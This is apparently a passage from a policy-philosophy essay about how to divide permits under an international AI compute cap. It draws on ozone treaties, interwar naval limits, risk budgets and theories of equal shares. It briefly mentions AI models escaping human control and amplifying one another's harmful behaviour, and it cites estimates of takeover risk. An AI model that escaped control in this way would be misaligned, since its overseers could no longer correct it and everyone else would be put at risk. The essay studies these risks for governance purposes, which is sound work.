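The original schedule limited each industrial country to its own 1986 level at first, then to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Because of this grandfathering, the countries that had used the most kept the largest shares at every step. Countries already building new plants could add those plants' output to their 1986 figures if they finished the plants by the end of 1990 and their consumption stayed below 0.5 kilograms per person. This suited the Soviet Union, which had new plants in its five-year plan.

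Developing countries got different terms under *Article 5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme. If they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, they could delay each step by ten years, but could not go above 0.3 kilograms in the meantime. They would then make their cuts from 0.3 kilograms or their average for 1995 to 1997, whichever was lower. Governments later applied the same test to production in the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

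This per-person limit did not give everyone an equal share. Americans used roughly 1.3 kilograms each in 1986, so even after halving that amount they would have had about twice the 0.3-kilogram ceiling for developing countries. Developing countries also had no lasting right to 0.3 kilograms. If a country averaged 0.05 kilograms per person from 1995 to 1997, it had to make its cuts from that level.

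### Commons, need or bargain

The argument for sharing the atmosphere fits the ozone layer rather well, because nobody made the layer, everyone needs it, and CFCs from one country thin it for all the others. Delegates gave industrial countries quotas based on past use, although the usual conclusion of that argument is a quota for each country based on its population.

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol allows a developing country to delay its cuts so that it can "meet its basic domestic needs", and the preamble also refers to developing countries' needs for these chemicals. Need is a sensible reason to let a country that is just beginning to buy refrigerators make its cuts later than one that already has them. But it doesn't explain why the delay was ten years, or why the ceiling was 0.3 kilograms rather than 0.2 or 0.5.

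Those numbers look more like the result of a bargain, and later events support that reading. China and India stayed out at first, arguing that industrial countries had caused the damage and should pay for substitutes. The original Article 5 only committed governments to "facilitate" aid, credits and access to technology. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrial countries had good reason to pay, since two billion people buying CFC refrigerators could have undone the cuts those countries had made. China and India also had a reason to join besides the money, because the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it.

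India and China's complaint resembled the commons argument in that both start from the harm some countries do to something everyone needs. But the complaint supports a demand for compensation, which a country can make without claiming an equal right to produce CFCs.

Governments also avoided the question of permanent shares by phasing out CFCs altogether. Industrial countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Once everyone's limit was heading to zero, governments only had to settle who could take longer and who would pay. A compute cap that left a large total in place for decades would make the question of permanent shares harder to avoid.

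### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and don't harm the ozone layer. But HFCs warm the planet, often thousands of times as much per kilogram as carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali agreed to bring HFCs under the same treaty, and Article 2J of the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol* now covers them.

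Each country's baseline comes from this formula:

baseline = average HFC level + k × earlier HCFC baseline.

HCFCs are an intermediate generation of chemicals, less damaging to ozone than CFCs, and including them gives countries credit for equipment that still has to switch. For most industrial countries, the HFC average covers 2011 to 2013 and k is 15%. Industrial countries must cut to 15% of their baselines by 2036. For developing countries, k is 65%. Most of them use an HFC average for 2020 to 2022 and must cut to 20% of their baselines by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states use 2024 to 2026 and must cut to 15% by 2047.

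The formula does not include population. HFCs use up the same absorptive capacity that Agarwal and Narain wanted to divide equally per person, so governments could have shared out a small part of it that way. Instead, they based the shares on past use, with larger allowances and more time for poorer countries. This doesn't refute the moral case for equal shares, but it suggests that governments won't be persuaded by that case just because a cap limits the use of a real natural resource.

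The Kigali baselines also have a weakness that a compute authority could easily copy: a country can raise its future limit by using more during the baseline years. India knew in 2016 that its consumption from 2024 to 2026 would determine its limit. Using three more tonnes over those years would raise its average by one tonne. Its limit is 100% of the baseline from 2028 to 2031, followed by five years each at 90%, 80% and 70%, so the three extra tonnes would allow it to use sixteen more by the end of 2046. The original treaty also based developing countries' limits on future consumption, but its ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person restricted what a country could gain by using more.

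The baseline period for India's group ends on 31 December 2026. Using later years was meant to be fair, because an average for 2011 to 2013 would have held countries to what they consumed before most of their people could afford air conditioning. But a company that expected 2028 to be the baseline year for compute would have a strong reason to fill its data centres that year, so a cap meant to slow AI would first speed it up.

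### Five navies and one ratio

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited the main naval powers to Washington in November 1921 and proposed that they stop. They signed a treaty the following February. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (H.M. Stationery Office, 1924) gives its purposes as helping to maintain peace and reducing "the burdens of competition in armament".

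The treaty limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The limits applied as countries replaced their old ships, so the fleets they could keep at first were somewhat different:

| Country | Fleet it could keep at first, after agreed changes (tons) | Eventual limit (tons) | Limit as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 100% |
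| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 33% |

The tonnage limits for Britain, the United States and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. Countries couldn't trade their tonnage because they had promised not to sell or give a warship to any foreign navy.

The treaty also contained both designs that people now call a compute cap. It limited each country's total for capital ships and aircraft carriers, as well as the size of each ship. For cruisers, it limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, so a country could build as many as it liked. Britain wanted no limit on the number because it needed cruisers to protect shipping across its empire. Douglas notes in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* that the disagreement over cruisers troubled relations between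 Britain and America for years.

### Why the ratio was 5:5:3

The American admirals had first worked out limits from what they thought the navy needed. Douglas writes that Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, complained that these limits would have meant an increase for the United States. He and Admiral Pratt decided to start from the navies' existing strength instead.

Hughes defended the choice in a telegram to Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He thought the countries could either keep competing or stop where they were. He insisted that the Americans had measured the fleets rather than picked a ratio for Japan. Japan's fleet, he said, was closer to half the size of the American one than to 60% of it, and the Americans had rounded up to be generous. He thought that if each country could ask for more based on its needs, they would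 soon be competing again.

Hughes made the measurement sound more neutral than it was. According to Tadashi Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021), the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5. Much of the difference from Hughes's figures presumably came from unfinished ships, which he counted by how complete they were. Allocating compute permits by existing capacity would raise the same argument over half-built data centres and chips on order.

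Japan's admirals wanted 70% because they calculated that seven tenths of their opponent's strength was enough to win a war close to home, in the western Pacific. The Americans had made much the same calculation, so they wanted Japan to have 60%. Japan accepted the lower figure in exchange for keeping a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and for a promise that Britain and the United States would not build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. An American fleet would then have to fight a long way from a good harbour, which gave Japan some of the security it had wanted from extra ships.

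Japan was not asking for equality at that point, and its chief delegate, Admiral Kato, told the conference that it had never claimed a navy as large as Britain's or America's (The Spectator, 1921). Italy did ask for equality with France, and got it. Quotas based on existing strength would have given France about a fifth more than Italy, as the table shows. Britain gave up an even larger lead over the United States because it expected to come third if the naval race continued.

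### Japan asks for equality

Japan's position changed over the next decade. At a second conference, in London in 1930, it accepted 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and about 70% in smaller warships overall, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Many naval officers were furious. By 1934 the government wanted to replace the ratios with a "common upper limit", a single maximum for every navy. Hirosi Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, explained this in a Philadelphia speech, which the Taranaki Daily News reported under the headline *NO RATIOS*. One of his reasons was that the ratio involved "the question of prestige", and he complained of a tendency to look down on Japan as "a spoiled child who may run amok at any moment."

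In December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. When the journalist Gareth Jones asked what a fair treaty would look like, Japan's navy minister, Admiral Osumi, said the three powers should "stand on equal footing" (Jones, 1935). Admiral Nagano, who led the Japanese delegation to the final conference, called for "equality in the national defence of each country" (Otago Daily Times, *ABSENCE OF POMP*, 1935).

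The American answer was that countries should be equally secure, not equally armed. Secretary of State Hull (1934) put it this way in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*. Norman Davis argued at greater length in January 1936, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, that a country's safety also depends on its coastline, its army, its distance from rivals and how many far-off territories it has to protect. Japan was far from the other two naval powers and had most of its interests nearby. With a navy as big as America's, Davis argued, it would be much stronger than it needed to be for defence. The British also objected, according to the newspaper report *IMPASSE REACHED*, that applying the common limit to all countries would give every small state the right to build a navy as large as its neighbours'.

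Davis was right that equal fleets wouldn't make countries equally safe. But the United States had changed its argument. In 1921 Hughes had refused to consider what Japan needed, and in 1936 Davis defended nearly the same ratio by saying that countries have different needs. Need also doesn't easily explain why Britain and the United States had the same tonnage limit, since Britain had an empire to protect across several oceans and the American navy's main job was to defend the continental United States. In reply, Saito made the good point that people who called Japan safe in its own waters assumed the American fleet might cross the Pacific to fight, but never considered that the Japanese fleet might.

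The Americans and British had reason to distrust the Japanese government's motives. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and when Jones asked Osumi why a country so easy to defend needed such a large navy, Osumi wouldn't discuss it. But a government can use a fair principle for bad ends, so they still had to answer the principle. Japan walked out of the conference that January, and the treaty expired at the end of the year.

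### Are chips more like CFCs or battleships?

A kilogram of a given CFC does about the same damage whoever releases it, so limiting total tonnage was a good way to limit the harm. A battleship does no harm while it sits in port, and how much it threatens another country depends on how many battleships that country has. Navies could therefore all shrink in proportion and leave everyone about as safe as before.

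AI chips have something in common with both CFCs and warships, though less with CFCs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares advanced AI chips to enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons but also has peaceful uses. A chip used to train a dangerous model this month may have been used last month to answer homework questions, so total compute is a much weaker measure of danger than total CFCs. Where governments mainly fear that a rival will get ahead, each worries about the other's compute as naval powers worried about each other's battleships.

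Under the repeal test, chips also belong with battleships. If governments had abandoned the Montreal Protocol, CFCs would have kept destroying ozone. When the naval treaty lapsed, countries resumed building ships, which was dangerous but did not deplete a natural stock. A shipyard in Yokosuka did not use up anything that a shipyard in Philadelphia needed, apart from ordinary materials such as steel. Repealing a compute cap would restart a competition in the same way.

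The arguments countries made for their share of warships apply surprisingly well to compute. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every country faces the same training ceiling, so none could complain of unequal limits like the 5:5:3 ratio. But an Executive Council would run the agreement and could change the ceiling, and its first members would be the United States and China, on the ground that this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". India or France might accept the ceiling but still object to two other countries deciding when it changes. Saito's remark about prestige would apply to that objection almost unchanged.

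Davis's point about security also applies to compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that holds, a country whose algorithms are a year behind would need three times as much compute to match its rival. Equal compute would leave it well behind, much as equal navies would have left some countries safer than others. The lagging country could ask for more compute on the same ground that the Americans used to refuse Japan. Its rival would probably reply, as Hughes did, that arguing from needs just restarts the race.

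### How often countries got equal shares

Neither the original Montreal limits nor the Kigali baselines gave countries equal shares, per person or per state. The naval treaty gave Britain and the United States equal shares, and did the same for France and Italy, but its other members refused Japan equality. Three treaty arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but they show that governments can demand equality in warships, which are entirely manufactured, and sometimes get it, without anyone claiming that the ships are a natural resource.

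They wanted equality between states. An equal split of the treaty's 1,715,000 tons among the five powers would have given each 343,000, which is 9% more than Japan's limit and nearly twice the limit for France or Italy. Relative to population, Japan already had a larger share than the United States. At the 1920 census figures, the limits came to about 5.7 kilograms of battleship per person in Japan and 5.0 in the United States.

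## Whether tolerable risk is the shared resource behind the cap

Unlike a battleship, an AI system that nobody could control would threaten its owner as well as its owner's rivals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes existential risk from AI as non-excludable, meaning that nobody can avoid exposure to it. This suggests the strongest reply to the artifact argument, which is that although people make chips and governments make permits, nobody made the world's limited capacity to bear dangerous AI development. Perhaps a compute cap measures that capacity, as an emissions budget measures the earth's capacity to absorb emissions.

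### The risk-budget argument

A risk budget is the total chance of catastrophe that a society is willing to accept, treated as a quantity that people can use up. One could argue that a compute cap divides up this budget.

1. There is a level of AI development beyond which the danger to everyone rises sharply.
2. That level exists before any treaty.
3. Each large training run uses up some of the margin below it.
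4. Nobody has a stronger claim to that margin than anyone else.

If people should share such things equally, everyone is due an equal share of the permission to carry out large runs.

Recent writers have used parts of this argument, mostly for other purposes. *CENTRY* (2026) sets a risk budget for one organisation's AI system. The data, hardware and models each have an allowance, and the system is acceptable only if its estimated risk is no greater than the sum of the allowances. If the allowances total 1% and the data and models account for 0.9% of risk, the hardware can add only 0.1%. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* applies a similar idea to society. It recommends estimating the total risk that an approach to AI poses and halting it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits.

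*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the language used for the atmosphere, proposing that societies treat AI as a commons and cap the use of resources. But the commons it describes is AI itself, which people build, so it is more like Ostrom's irrigation canals than the air.

### A real danger and a chosen limit

The best part of the argument is its claim that the danger exists before any treaty. This claim passes the repeal test, because a system capable of killing everyone would be just as dangerous if governments repealed the cap. People who don't expect such a danger will reject the claim, but they also have little reason to want a cap on these grounds.

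However, a danger isn't automatically a resource. Extinction would threaten everyone at once, and each person would face the whole danger no matter how many others did. People can instead divide permission to add to the danger, and the amount of permission depends on how much danger they will accept.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. If an AI takeover would cause extinction immediately or not at all, the planner would accept a risk of up to 0.28%. If the AI might instead prove impossible to correct and cause extinction fifty years later, the limit rises to 1.2%. If each large run carried a 0.1% chance of disaster, the lower limit would allow two runs and the higher one twelve.

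People also choose the limit behind an emissions budget, but scientists can then estimate how many tonnes it allows. Nobody can estimate with any confidence how much compute a limit on AI risk allows. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers limits on risk itself more principled than limits on what a system can do, but harder to apply. By late 2025, most developers had not tried to set limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the developers it covered stated the risk they would tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity. xAI did name a severity for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it set no limit for losing control of a system.

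### Compute as a proxy for danger

Even with an agreed risk budget, a compute cap would measure that budget only if danger closely tracked compute, and Christoph warns that compute is not harm. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy." *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls compute thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk."

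*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists reasons for using compute as a proxy for risk, mainly that officials can count it, detect it and restrict access to it. These properties make compute easy to regulate, but they don't connect it with danger, since officials could also count a material like aluminium. That connection comes from a separate finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute.

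Researchers disagree about how good a proxy for risk training compute is. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts training compute, which is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk, with records of how people use a model, which are a better guide but harder to obtain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who held developers and governments mainly responsible for most risks and assigned comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing infrastructure. This fits Christoph's warning but is weak evidence for it, because a supplier can be blameless even if danger grows with the compute it supplies.

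The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for the same amount of compute being more dangerous in some uses than in others. Its technical body could exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even for runs above the normal limit.

Developers can also make a model more capable without training it more, by letting it use more compute when it answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a rough formula:

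capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute),

where a and b are weights. If the weights are equal, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute can catch up by using a hundred times as much for inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives a similar example. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may take only 10^24 in another that reasons for longer or tries many answers. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it would catch the first model and miss the second.

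Better algorithms lower the amount of compute at which danger begins. If that amount is 10^26 FLOP now and keeps falling threefold a year, it will be about 3 × 10^25 next year and about 10^24 in four years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Unlike an emissions budget, which shrinks as people emit, the safe amount of compute can shrink because of a better algorithm even if every data centre is idle.

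Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold regularly, for instance when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This would keep the proxy usable. But anyone promised an equal share of the safe compute would see that share shrink every year, even if nobody else took any of it.

### How risk adds up across runs

Suppose ten companies each carry out one run with a 0.1% chance of disaster. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

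1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 0.996%,

which is almost exactly the 1% that simple addition gives. A hundred such runs give 9.5% instead of 10%. Addition fails badly only for much larger numbers, such as a thousand runs, where the true figure is 63%. For small risks, then, a risk budget can work much like any other budget.

Real runs may not be independent. If all ten companies use the same training method and the danger lies in a hidden flaw in it, there may be a 0.1% chance that every run is disastrous and a 99.9% chance that none is. The first run then carries the full 0.1% risk, and the other nine add none. The total risk could also be larger than the sum of the risks from each run. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that several models that had escaped human control might amplify one another's harmful behaviour.

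Williams and colleagues also show that harms add up in different ways. A second model with a 1% chance of escaping control could double the total chance that one escapes. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users, whichever models they use. If a terrorist can already get help from one badly protected model, a second may add little, although Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can rely on this, because the terrorist may not know about the first model or may achieve more with both.

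A company might still argue that its model uses up none of the margin because a rival's model is already as dangerous. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Precautions at any one mine would not have saved the worker, yet courts in some places would hold all five liable. A permit system could likewise charge each company for a danger that others would have created anyway.

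### Why risk may not add up across FLOP

A compute budget limits total FLOP, not the number of runs. If p(c) is the chance that a run of size c causes disaster, the total risk of several independent runs is roughly p(c₁) + p(c₂) + …, as long as each risk is small. This sum depends only on total compute if p(c) is proportional to c. Carbon dioxide comes close to meeting the equivalent condition, because a tonne causes about the same warming whether it comes from one power station or a thousand cars.

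AI training probably doesn't meet it. The table uses invented figures to show the total chance of disaster when laboratories divide 10^27 FLOP in different ways. In each column, a run of 10^26 FLOP has a 0.1% chance of causing disaster.

| How laboratories use 10^27 FLOP | If danger is proportional to a run's size | If danger is proportional to the square of a run's size | If runs below 5 × 10^25 FLOP are harmless |
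|---|---|---|---|
| 10 runs of 10^26 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 runs of 10^25 | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1,000 runs of 10^24 | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |

This is a serious problem for the risk-budget argument, because its first premise is that danger rises sharply beyond some level. If that is true of single runs, total compute is a poor measure of danger, and a ceiling on each run would do more good, though it would leave nothing to share. Scher and colleagues seem to reason this way. They exempt runs below 10^22 FLOP because models of that size have so far appeared innocuous, and they don't limit the number of these runs. A million of them could use about ten times as much compute as the largest training runs to date.

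Defenders of a shared budget can reply that small runs don't always stay separate. Ansari lists ways to get around a training threshold, including fine-tuning an existing model and reusing its components. Inspectors would have to count linked runs together, which makes the ceiling stricter but doesn't create a shared total. The defenders' case is stronger for harms that grow with the number of users, since more use takes more compute. A cap that covered inference would limit those harms, at least roughly.

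A regulator could also budget the estimated risk of each run instead of its FLOP. Christoph's risk-weighted permits come close to this, and Christoph compares them to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. This design fits the argument best, but it also depends most on risk estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence.

### What a safe run leaves behind

A run that causes no disaster may leave the margin of tolerable risk unchanged. Before the ten runs in the earlier example, the chance that at least one would cause a disaster was about 1%. If all ten end safely and leave no lasting danger, that risk has passed, and an eleventh run carries a 0.1% chance of disaster, just as the first did. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, keeps warming the planet whether or not a disaster has happened yet. Governments may have good reason to stop after ten runs, but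 they would be limiting how often they take the risk rather than protecting a depleted stock.

Some runs leave danger behind. If a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall every copy, and somebody may find a harmful use for it years later. Researchers can also learn from a run how to build the next dangerous system with less compute. In these cases later developers have less room, and the comparison with emissions is much closer. But the loss depends on what developers publish and learn, so two runs of the same size can use up very different amounts of the margin of tolerable risk.

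### Who made the margin

Safeguards cast doubt on the idea that nobody has a special claim to the margin. Suppose a 1% risk budget allows ten runs, and a laboratory invents a safeguard that halves the danger of each, so that the budget allows twenty. A follower of Locke could say that the laboratory has earned some of the extra ten, as a farmer earns her wheat. People who secure hospitals against cyberattacks also enlarge the margin, because they make the same AI system less dangerous. Forests raised a similar difficulty in the case of the atmosphere, but there people had mostly preserved a natural capacity, whereas safeguards are inventions.

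The inventor has a claim only to the extra room. Nobody invented human vulnerability, and everyone has an equal claim to survive. This is probably why the premise about equal claims is attractive. But an equal claim to survive is a reason to protect people equally, which is different from giving them equal permission to endanger one another.

### Equal permission or equal protection

The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people have a right to roughly the same degree of security. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, explains that on Fletcher's view, people who cause harm should pay if they imposed a greater risk on the victim than the victim imposed on them. Two pilots endanger each other about equally, so neither is automatically liable if they collide. A pilot whose plane falls on a house is liable, because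 homeowners don't endanger planes. AI developers may endanger one another about equally, as pilots do, but nearly everyone else is in the same position as the homeowners, bearing a risk they don't impose in return.

Equal permits would give everyone formal control over a share of the risk but almost no protection from it. If a 1% chance of disaster were divided equally among 8.3 billion people, a laboratory would need the permits of 830 million people for one run with a 0.1% chance of disaster. A farmer in Malawi could sell her permit for some money. If she kept it unused, she would lower the chance of disaster by only about one in a trillion and would still face the rest.

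A person can have equal protection from danger without holding a permit. A cap of ten runs protects her equally well whether one company carries out all ten or ten companies carry out one each, provided the runs are equally safe. If they aren't, she is better off when the safest developers get the permits. A right not to be endangered therefore gives no reason yet to divide permits equally, and it gives some reason to favor the safest developers.

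Hurd thinks Fletcher's theory fails, partly because it implies that people should pay for imposing unequal risks even when no harm follows, which is not how accident law works. For AI, that implication looks like an advantage, because nobody could sue after extinction. Developers would have to pay beforehand, for example by buying permits. Another legal scholar, Mark Geistfeld, argues that a government cannot ensure that people are adequately secure from the cumulative threat of harm unless regulators, criminal law and accident law work together. This is a reason to watch the total risk as well as the risk from each run.

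In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions, but allows other considerations to override it. If everyone could insist on this right, people would block one another from doing almost anything, and any resident could stop strangers from driving through town. Hansson would let people impose a risk on someone only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage." If the system didn't have to be equitable, a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside that society.

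Under this rule, the farmer could demand a fair share of AI's benefits, such as better medicine or income, but she wouldn't need a share of the training. She might also reject the bargain. Hansson points out that weighing small risks against benefits works well for road safety, where luck evens out over many separate decisions. Other decisions can't even out a nuclear war, however many there are, and the same is true of extinction by AI.

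### A say over the cap

A right not to be endangered doesn't determine how small a danger is acceptable. Hansson recalls Robert Nozick's problem that if stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, there is no principled point at which a chance of killing her becomes too small to count. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, takes it as clear that people need others' consent to impose some risks on them but not other risks. Drivers don't need each pedestrian's consent, but it is hard to believe that anyone may impose a 1% chance of killing everyone without consent. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously, so the closest practical substitute may be to give everyone an equal say in choosing the limit.

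Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk is undemocratic because it rests on ethical assumptions that most people don't share. Their criticism matters more if experts' judgments determine how much danger everyone must live with. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus on safety.

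But their own draft gives the public little say over the limit. The United States and China could each veto changes. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limit alone, but only for thirty days unless both governments approved. If a new algorithm made runs just below 10^24 FLOP dangerous, either government could bring back the old limit after thirty days by withholding approval, and people in every other country would face the danger without a vote.

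## Arguments for equal shares that need no natural commons

People with no vote on the cap might at least want a share of the permits' value. If the artifact argument is right, they can't claim one as part-owners of a commons. But Müller thought that Arthur and Bert should get equal shares of permits that a regulator had invented, because neither had a special claim to them. Other writers have argued for equal shares of unearned windfalls and of scarce jobs, and a third argument starts from what people produce by jointly holding back. None of these arguments depends on a natural commons, but they don't all lead to strict equality.

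### Windfalls and manna

The windfall argument starts from the fact that permission to use a chip for a year becomes valuable on the day a cap takes effect, although nobody has made anything new.

1. The cap gives permits a value that nobody earned.
2. Before the authority hands them out, nobody has a special claim to them.
3. If nobody has a special claim to a good, everyone's claim to it is equally strong.
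4. An authority facing equally strong claims should divide the good equally unless it has a reason not to.

So the authority should start from equal shares and depart from them only for a reason.

In *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman imagined travellers on a spaceship who are about to settle a new world. The only resource there is manna, which can turn into any object they want. There isn't enough for everyone to have all they want, so they discuss how to divide it before they land. Anyone who asks for a larger share must give a reason, and Ackerman doesn't let her argue that her idea of a good life is better than the others' or that she is a better person. She can still ask for an equal share, because she then only has to say that she is at least as good as anyone else.

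*Ideology and Truth-Seeking in Liberal Theory* objects that Ackerman manipulated these dialogues so that rival principles would fail the test. Whether or not that is fair, some reasons for unequal shares of compute would pass. Suppose a laboratory asks for extra permits because its training runs are half as likely to cause a disaster. It isn't claiming to be superior, and people with very different ideas of a good life could accept its reason. A hospital's need for compute to read scans could pass too. Equal division wins easily on the spaceship partly because the travellers know of so few differences between them that could justify unequal shares.

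Even an opponent of redistribution can accept equality as a starting point. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a social pie that somehow appears and that nobody has a claim to. If people had to agree unanimously on how to divide it, and couldn't use threats or hold out for more, he thinks they would find equal shares plausible. If the size of the pie depended on how they divided it, they might accept unequal shares that made the smallest one larger. In that case, and in a similar one about manna from heaven, they would be following what Rawls called the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

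The total benefit to be shared can vary with compute too, since Christoph's risk-weighted permits allow more runs under the same cap if developers are careful. If the extra runs make medicine cheaper for everyone, rewarding careful developers could leave even the poorest people better off than equal treatment would. In that case, the windfall argument supports priority for the worst-off instead of equality.

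Nozick uses an example to show how ordinary goods differ from manna from heaven. He imagines students who have sat an examination but haven't seen their marks, and who must divide the total among themselves. They would probably give everyone the same mark, which ignores who answered the questions well. Chips seem more like marks than manna, because Nvidia and TSMC spent years learning to make them and data-centre owners paid for them. Treating a compute budget as a windfall therefore appears to ignore what these companies did.

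The reply is that the authority is handing out permits, which the companies didn't make. In another version of Nozick's story, the students see a sheet headed "ENTITLEMENTS" that lists each student's grade. A similar sheet for the AI industry, written the day before the cap, would list millions of chips but no permits.

Nozick also wrote that things come into the world already attached to people who are entitled to them. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, answers that people create nothing from nothing, so whatever they own now was made from something that once had no owner. That answer would bring the natural commons back into the argument. Permits allow a simpler answer, because they contain no raw materials and belong to nobody until the authority issues them.

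However, part of the permits' value had an earlier owner. In the earlier example, a permit was worth $15,000, but chip owners were already earning $4,000 of that before the cap, so only the other $11,000 is plainly a windfall. The owners could say that the $4,000 was their reward for building early, when others hesitated. They may deserve some compensation for losing it, but only for the time new factories would have taken to compete it away.

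Nobody would pay for a permit if AI companies hadn't made compute so useful. The companies might also cite this as a reason they should get the permits, but it doesn't make the permits theirs. A popular bakery raises the value of the empty lot next door, and the baker still has to buy the lot if she wants it. She already earns her reward by selling bread, as AI companies do by selling access to their models.

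Equally strong claims don't always require equal shares. If ten laboratories each need 10^26 FLOP for a useful run and the budget covers only one run, a tenth of it is of little use to any of them. A lottery for the whole budget would respect their claims just as well as equal shares. Letting laboratories trade their shares would also mostly solve the problem, because one could buy the other nine shares.

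Governments have a better claim than companies to have made the permits, since they wrote the treaty. Writing it may give them a claim to the permits, just as growing wheat may give a farmer a claim to the wheat. But someone can make a thing without being entitled to everything that other people will pay for it. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has defended that view about jobs, which people clearly create.

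### Rents on scarce jobs

In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed*, Van Parijs (1991) argues for an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no duty to work. The title refers to a remark by Rawls that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Van Parijs's argument about jobs has four steps.

1. People should have equal shares of valuable assets to which nobody has a prior claim.
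2. When there is unemployment, many jobs pay more than it would take to get someone equally able to do them.
3. The excess is a rent, which workers receive largely because they were lucky enough to get the job.
4. Nobody has a prior claim to that rent.

Everyone is therefore due an equal share of it, including the surfers.

Employers have reason to pay more than they must, because replacing staff is expensive and people work harder when they have a well-paid job to lose. Wages may therefore stay high while equally able people who would accept less remain out of work. According to *Who Exploits Who*, Van Parijs wants to tax "external assets", valuable things that no living person created, such as land and what earlier generations left behind. Jobs count as external assets only "to some extent", because an employer creates the job but not the unemployment that makes it so valuable.

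Suppose ten million equally able people want to work and there are nine million jobs, each paying $40,000. Those without a job would do the same work for $30,000, so each job carries a rent of $10,000. The rents come to $90 billion, or $9,000 for each of the ten million. If a tax collected all of this and paid it out equally, a worker would pay $10,000, get $9,000 back and end up with $39,000. An unemployed person would get $9,000. The gap between them would be $30,000, just enough to make the work worth doing, so neither would have reason to envy the other.

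Van Parijs points out that a market in jobs could do the same thing. Everyone would start with a tradable right to an equal share of the available jobs, which is nine tenths of a job in the example. People who wanted a whole job would buy another tenth for $1,000, and people who didn't want one would sell their nine tenths for $9,000. Replacing jobs with chip-years turns this into a compute cap with equal, tradable permits.

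In practice no tax could collect all the job rents, because employers would offer fewer jobs and people would work less. But the authority can collect the whole value of the permits without reducing their number, because it fixes that number itself.

The obvious objection is that somebody created those jobs. Without the baker there would be no bakery jobs and no rents from them, so it seems wrong for strangers to claim a share. Nozick argues more broadly that giving citizens a legal claim to part of everything a society produces makes them part-owners of the people who produce it.

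In the example, though, the tax falls on the worker's rent rather than the baker's profit. The baker chose to pay $40,000 because it suited her. Van Parijs gave a similar answer about the workers themselves in a 2009 lecture that van der Veen quotes in *Why auntie's boring tea parties matter for the fair distribution of gifts*. Having to sit through a rich aunt's dull tea parties to stay in her will doesn't mean you deserve her whole fortune, and going to the office every morning doesn't mean you deserve your whole salary, most of which depends on circumstances you didn't choose.

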